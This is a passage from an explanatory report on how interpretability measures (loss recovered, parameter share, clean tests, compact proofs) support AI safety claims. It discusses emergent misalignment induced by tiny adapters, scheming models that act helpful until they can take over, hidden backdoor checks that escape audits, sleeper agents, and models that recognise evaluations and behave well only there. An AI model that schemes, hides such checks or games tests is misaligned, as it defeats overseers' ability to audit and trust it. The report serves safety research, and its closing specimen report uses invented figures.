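The stronger evidence comes from an experiment during generation. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs, and compared this with doing the same for random heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of responses that were misaligned but coherent.

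| Fine-tuning topic | Nothing replaced | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In each case, the top five heads had a larger effect than any of ten random sets. But more than half of the misalignment remained in the medical copy. Each percentage is based on only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each. Haseeb and Tahir don't claim to have found the complete circuit or the smallest one. A replaced head may also pass on changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers, so the result doesn't show which weights cause the misalignment.

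### Small additions that change behavior

Pruning shows what a behavior depends on, and training an adapter shows how small a change can produce it. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two small trained matrices to a weight matrix. The smallest version is rank-one, like the subcomponents in parameter decomposition. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, a rank-one adapter has 19,000 parameters, or about 0.0001% of a 14-billion-parameter model.

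*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-one adapter can cause emergent misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied a version of Qwen2.5-14B with rank-one adapters on nine layers. A model could therefore share more than 99.99% of its parameters with a well-understood model and still behave much worse.

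An adapter with few parameters can still make a large change. The rank-one setup in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which follows the earlier work, uses a scaling factor of 256 to enlarge the adapter's contribution. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* found that misalignment was low at the lowest ranks and peaked at intermediate ones, so the smallest adapter isn't always the most harmful. An adapter produces misaligned answers only in combination with the model it modifies, which supplies their language and knowledge.

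### The search procedure and its limit

The work on harmful responses and emergent misalignment suggests a general procedure for finding small components that a behavior depends on:

1. Collect examples of the behavior and a comparison set of ordinary text.
2. Estimate how much removing each component would affect each set.
3. Remove the components that matter for the behavior but not for the ordinary text, choosing the cut-offs on separate data.
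4. Compare the result with removing random components of similar size from the same places, and with removing the next-highest-ranked ones.
5. Test the altered model on new examples of the behavior and on harmless requests that resemble them.

The first step is the main limitation. On requests without the code phrase, changing the −40 weight in the invented filter has no effect, so the weight's gradient and score are exactly zero, no matter how many such requests are tested.

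Even one example of the phrase may not be enough, because the score estimates the effect of removing a weight by scaling up the effect of a small change to it. Suppose the filter complies with probability 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is its danger score. On a very dangerous request with the code phrase, s is 10 − 40 = −30, so compliance is almost certain and a small change to the weight has almost no effect. The estimated increase in loss from removing the weight is less than a billionth of a nat. Actually removing it changes s to 10 and raises the loss by 10 nats. The weight would still rank first on that request alone, but its score would be negligible when averaged with requests on which the filter is less certain. Removing candidates one at a time avoids this error but requires a separate run for each.

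Researchers studying emergent misalignment have examples of the behavior because they created it on purpose, but an auditor who suspects a hidden behavior usually has none. If an earlier version of the model is available, the auditor can subtract its weights from the current ones to find everything that changed, and a rank-one adapter would be obvious. The subtraction shows where the weights changed but not what the change does, and it can't reveal a behavior that the earlier version already had.

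## How to choose the measure that a safety claim needs

The right measure of an explanation depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. An average can support the claim that an explanation describes most of a model's ordinary behavior, but it can't show that the model will never do a particular dangerous thing. Even if a million independent tests find no failure, the model could still fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses, or more often if people use it differently from the testers.

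### Four kinds of claim

Most safety claims based on interpretability are of four kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What parameter share adds | What average behavior share adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model mostly works as described | The rise in loss when the explanation replaces the model | How much nobody has examined | Direct support |
| A named behavior runs through a known part | Tests that keep only that part, and tests that remove it | How small the part is | Very little if the behavior is rare |
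| An edit removed a behavior | Tests on new examples before and after the edit | How small the edit is | A check for general damage |
| A dangerous behavior is absent | A limit from relevant tests, a deliberate search for failures, or a proof | Very little | Almost nothing |

To claim that a model mostly works as described, a developer should run the explanation in place of the model and report the average rise in loss, since the claim is about average behavior.

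A claim such as "these 12 attention heads make the model refuse requests for malware" needs tests on requests for malware. The tests should measure whether the heads are sufficient and necessary for refusal, and compare them with 12 random heads from the same layers. Loss on ordinary text hardly matters, because so little of that text contains a refusal.

Average loss shows only whether an edit damaged the rest of the model. Later fine-tuning can undo an edit, as it partly did after Orgad and colleagues' pruning, so "suppressed" is often a better word than "removed". Anyone who claims to have removed a behavior should report what happened when they tried to bring it back.

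Claiming that a dangerous behavior is absent is the hardest, because the claim covers inputs that nobody has tried.

### How much it means when an audit finds nothing

Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving its developers. They examine the explained parts of the model and find none. How much this should reassure them depends on d, the probability that they would have found the mechanism if it existed. If they never raise false alarms, finding nothing is 1/(1 − d) times as likely for a model without the mechanism as for a model with it, and this number is called the likelihood ratio.

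The auditors can miss the mechanism because it lies outside the explained parts, or because they see it but don't recognize it. So d is the chance that it lies in the explained parts, multiplied by the chance that they recognize it if it does.

| Chance it lies in the explained parts | Chance they recognize it there | d | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it exists, after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
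| 90% | 80% | 72% | 3.6 | 3.0% |
| 30% | 80% | 24% | 1.3 | 7.8% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 5.3% |

Explaining 90% of the parameters doesn't guarantee the top row's 90% chance that a mechanism for deception is in the explained parts. Researchers tend to explain the easiest parts first, and such a mechanism is probably not among them, so the chance could be closer to 30%. The audit would then provide very little reassurance. The bottom row shows that even nearly complete coverage is of limited use if auditors recognize the mechanism only half the time.

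The skeptical side in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* doubted that interpretability would ever justify a likelihood ratio above 10 against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well until it can act on them. A ratio of 10 requires a d of 90% and would lower the auditors' estimate of the probability of scheming from 10% to 1.1%.

The skeptics thought that even a complete explanation might not be enough. They imagined a huge program with variables that people can understand, in which each section makes sense on its own. The sections could still interact in unforeseen ways that amount to scheming.

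They thought that finding strong evidence of deception could be much easier than ruling it out. Interpretability might help researchers construct an input that leads a model to try to take control, and they could then run the model on that input and watch what it does.

Auditors could try to estimate d by planting a deceptive mechanism in a test model and seeing whether their method finds it. The skeptics saw a problem with this too. If the team that plants the mechanism may use only simple methods, such as fine-tuning on examples, the mechanism may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. If the team may use any method, it can design the mechanism to defeat the audit. Running both tests would still give a rough range for d.

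### Would explaining 99.9% of the loss expose a scheming model?

Researchers disagree about how likely an audit is to find scheming when an explanation recovers 99.9% of the loss. Some argue that the percentage guarantees nothing, because a scheming model could act like a helpful assistant except when it had a chance to take over. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would then recover 100% of the loss on any text without such a chance, and the model would still be dangerous. The percentage could offer a guarantee only if the developer deployed the explanation instead of the model.

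Others reply that such an explanation doesn't describe how the model works. They expect a scheming model to reason about deception on a fairly large share of inputs, so a truly human-understandable explanation that recovers 99.9% of the loss would probably have to include enough of this reasoning for people to notice it. They would also use a method such as causal scrubbing to check that the explanation matches the model's internals. However, they accept that the missing 0.1% could be decisive, and that someone could have planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger.

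The arithmetic supports their caution about the last 0.1%. If the gap between the baseline loss and the original loss is 8 nats, 0.1% of it is 0.008 nats per token. That is the average of a 5-nat effect on one token in 625, which is far more often than a backdoor would need to act.

Whether ordinary scheming would show up depends on whether the model needs it for its everyday answers. If the model gives good answers because it works out what its developers want to see, its answers would be worse without that reasoning, so an explanation that left it out could not recover 99.9% of the loss.

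Suppose a model has ordinary machinery for giving good answers, plus a separate check for whether it could safely take over. If the check comes out "no" on every test input, it never affects the answers, so an explanation can leave it out without lowering its score. Causal scrubbing on those inputs wouldn't detect the check either, because it would only swap one "no" for another. A high score is therefore good evidence against scheming that shapes every answer, provided that people understand the explanation, but almost no evidence against a separate check of this kind.

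An incomplete explanation of a model can still help researchers monitor it. In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers explain a model's behavior on trusted inputs and raise an alarm when it later does something the explanation doesn't cover, so they don't have to know in advance what the new behavior will be. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports early evidence that a related approach could help with sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. Some of these features interacted strongly in the sleeper agents.

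### Listing every feature

Another hope, known as enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and check that none of them is dangerous. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features for a single layer. A person reading one feature per minute without a break would need 30 years to read them all. AI models can label features much faster, so the length of the list may not be the main obstacle.

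More seriously, autoencoders don't reproduce activations exactly, so a dangerous feature could be missing from the list. There may also be no single feature to find. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* expected deception to split into many smaller features that blend into ordinary reasoning about other people. And 16 million features form about 128 trillion pairs, so nobody can check every interaction by reading.

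Another participant suggested asking how much each increase in the share of features explained should raise confidence, since there is probably no single threshold for safety. The likelihood ratio supports this approach, because it rises only from 2 to 2.5 when d rises from 50% to 60%, but from 10 to 100 when d rises from 90% to 99%. Explaining the last few percent of features therefore raises confidence the most, but only if auditors almost always recognize a dangerous feature when they see it.

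AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more broadly that compressing a model into an explanation short enough for people to grasp loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. This is a strong argument against relying on a short summary of an entire model, but a weaker one against a detailed explanation of one behavior, which can include that behavior's edge cases if researchers look for them.

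### What a million clean tests establish

Developers can also test for a behavior directly, without explaining anything. As with the tests of a side channel, a clean result still leaves an upper limit on how often failures could occur. After n independent tests without a failure, the limit at 95% confidence is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After a million tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to 3 in a billion would take a billion tests without a failure. A single failure in the million tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 in a million.

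The tests have to be independent. If testers collect 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, they have a million answers but only 1,000 prompts. If failures depend mainly on the prompt, the limit is closer to 3 in 1,000.

Choosing more relevant inputs can help more than adding tests. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for dangerous help, and the model fails only on such requests. A million randomly chosen requests would include only about 100 dangerous ones. If the developer finds no failures in that million, the 95% upper limit is about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. If the developer instead tests 100,000 dangerous requests and finds no failures, the limit is about 3 failures per 100,000 dangerous requests. A billion uses would include about that many dangerous requests, so the limit falls from 3,000 failures to 3, with a tenth as many tests. This requires the developer to know which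 requests are dangerous and to test ones like those people will actually send.

These limits hold only if the tests resemble real use. If requests that cause failures are 100 times as common in use as in the tests, the limit of 3,000 becomes 300,000. If the tests contain no such requests, they provide no limit.

A model can also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this misaligned behavior. The 8% isn't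 a reliable estimate for real use either, since it comes from an altered model in artificial situations.

Interpretability can help developers decide which clean test results to trust. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. The descriptions showed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

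According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, this method detected awareness of testing more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of them, the model never mentioned it. The rate on ordinary use was 4%, which the researchers treated as noise, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. The descriptions also need checking, because a language model can describe something that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods.

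### Proofs that don't depend on sampling

The compact proofs method uses an explanation of a model to prove a guaranteed minimum for its performance, and the proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the method to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of the model with the worst possible values.

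Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 5 over every other answer, and the unexplained part can change that lead by at most 3. The right answer then wins by at least 2. If the explained part gave a lead of only 2, the unexplained part could erase it, so we would have to count the answer as wrong in a proof, even if the model gets it right in practice. A proof must cover every bad case, whereas the adversarial ablation that Bushnaq and colleagues used searches for bad cases and can miss the worst one.

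Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could run a model on every one. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running every input proves a model's accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and requires no understanding of the model.

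The models work in a simple way. The attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, and copies the numbers it attends to. Using part of this explanation, the researchers needed to check only sequences with at most three different numbers to calculate a limit for all the others. The resulting proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3% and took about 2²⁵ operations, 4 million times fewer than running every input. A shorter proof that used more of the explanation took 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

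We can measure an explanation by the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee. A better explanation should give a stronger guarantee for the same amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity. A lookup table scores poorly because checking every entry takes about as long as running the model on every input.

The guarantees weaken quickly because worst cases compound. In one example from the slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the true maximum of a quantity was about 1.8. One approximation gave an upper bound of 2.0, but another that worked through a product of matrices step by step gave an upper bound of 97.

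The same happens from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a formula that amounts to

error limit after a layer = K × error limit before it + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 295, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

Researchers also had to write the early proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder instead, and tests the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The guarantees were informative for single MLP layers but too weak to be informative for the whole model. The method is not yet practical for large models.

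*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) describes compact proofs, and methods for finding circuits with provable guarantees, as limited to small models. Other researchers prove narrower statements. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove facts about a transformer's attention that hold for a limited range of changes around one input. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a solver checks, for example, whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on a specified set of inputs. The paper explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

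Apart from the problem of scale, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker needs only one of them. To rule out a dangerous behavior, researchers would have to prove that it doesn't happen on any permitted input, which requires an exact definition of the behavior. Helping someone build a weapon is harder to define exactly than naming the wrong number.

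### Judging interpretability by its results

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should judge even attempts to reverse-engineer whole models by results on useful tasks, "not approximation error". Their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved its scores on measures such as loss recovered at a given sparsity, but could not tell what a lower error would allow anyone to do, or how low it had to be.

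They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

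A task can also test understanding. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues recommend as an example to follow, researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Repeating such experiments would help auditors estimate d, which they can't estimate from a loss score.

But good performance on a task can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so passes its benchmark but misses strategic deception. Methods based on a model's internals also have to compete with methods that take less work, such as asking the model, so researchers may abandon work that improves understanding but not the score. A higher score may be enough for a developer to show that an edit works, but it doesn't show that a behavior depends on a particular part of the model.

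Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to investigate why models misbehaved in real incidents.

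This shift suggests that Anthropic's near-term evidence will consist more of findings about particular behaviors, like those from the Opus 4.6 audit, than of a rising percentage of the model explained. It doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible. If a system card (a developer's published report on a model and its tests) or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) gives such a percentage, readers should check which of the four kinds of claim the developer is using it to support.

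### A specimen report

The report below uses invented figures for an invented customer-service model. The developer's main concern is whether the model discloses one customer's account details to another. The explained parts recover 98.1% of the loss, but without the unexplained parts the model would disclose account details in 8% of the tests that request them.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-2B, edited version, with 2.0 billion parameters including embeddings |
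| Parameter share | 55% of parameters are in parts whose labels passed a test on new text. 2% are in parts whose effects researchers correctly predicted before changing them. |
| Ordinary behavior | On new customer chats, the loss is 2.40 nats for the full model and 2.56 with only the explained parts. Loss recovered is 98.1%, measured from uniform guessing (10.82 nats). Pretraining compute recovered is 22%. |
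| Part behind the decision | 30 attention heads, with 1.5% of the parameters. The margin for declining over disclosing is 6 in the full model, 1 with all heads ablated, 5 with only these heads and 3 without them. Faithfulness is 80% and the kill score is 60%. For 30 random heads, the kill score is 4%. |
| Replacement values | Activations from a matched request in which customers ask for their own details |
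| Decision-relevant behavior | The full model declined all 20,000 test requests for another customer's details. With only the explained parts, it declined 18,400 (92%). |
| Limit from sampling | At most 0.015% of such requests lead to a disclosure, at 95% confidence. That allows 6 disclosures among the 40,000 such requests expected each month, if they resemble the test requests. |
| Deliberate search | Testers with access to the weights spent 200 hours trying to cause a disclosure and found none. This doesn't give a failure rate. |
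| Effect of the edit | Before the edit, 61 of 1,000 requests disguised as forwarded support tickets caused a disclosure. After it, none of 1,000 new ones did. After a random edit of the same size, 59 did. |
| Side effects and recovery | The model now wrongly declines 5% of harmless forwarded tickets, up from 2%. After further fine-tuning on ordinary chats, 12 of 1,000 disguised requests caused a disclosure again. |
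| Claims the evidence supports | The explained parts reproduce most of the model's average performance on ordinary chats. The 30 heads play a large part in declining. The edit suppresses disclosures through disguised tickets, but further fine-tuning can partly undo it. |
| Claims it doesn't support | The model never discloses account details. The explained parts are enough to prevent disclosure. The edit permanently removed the behavior. |
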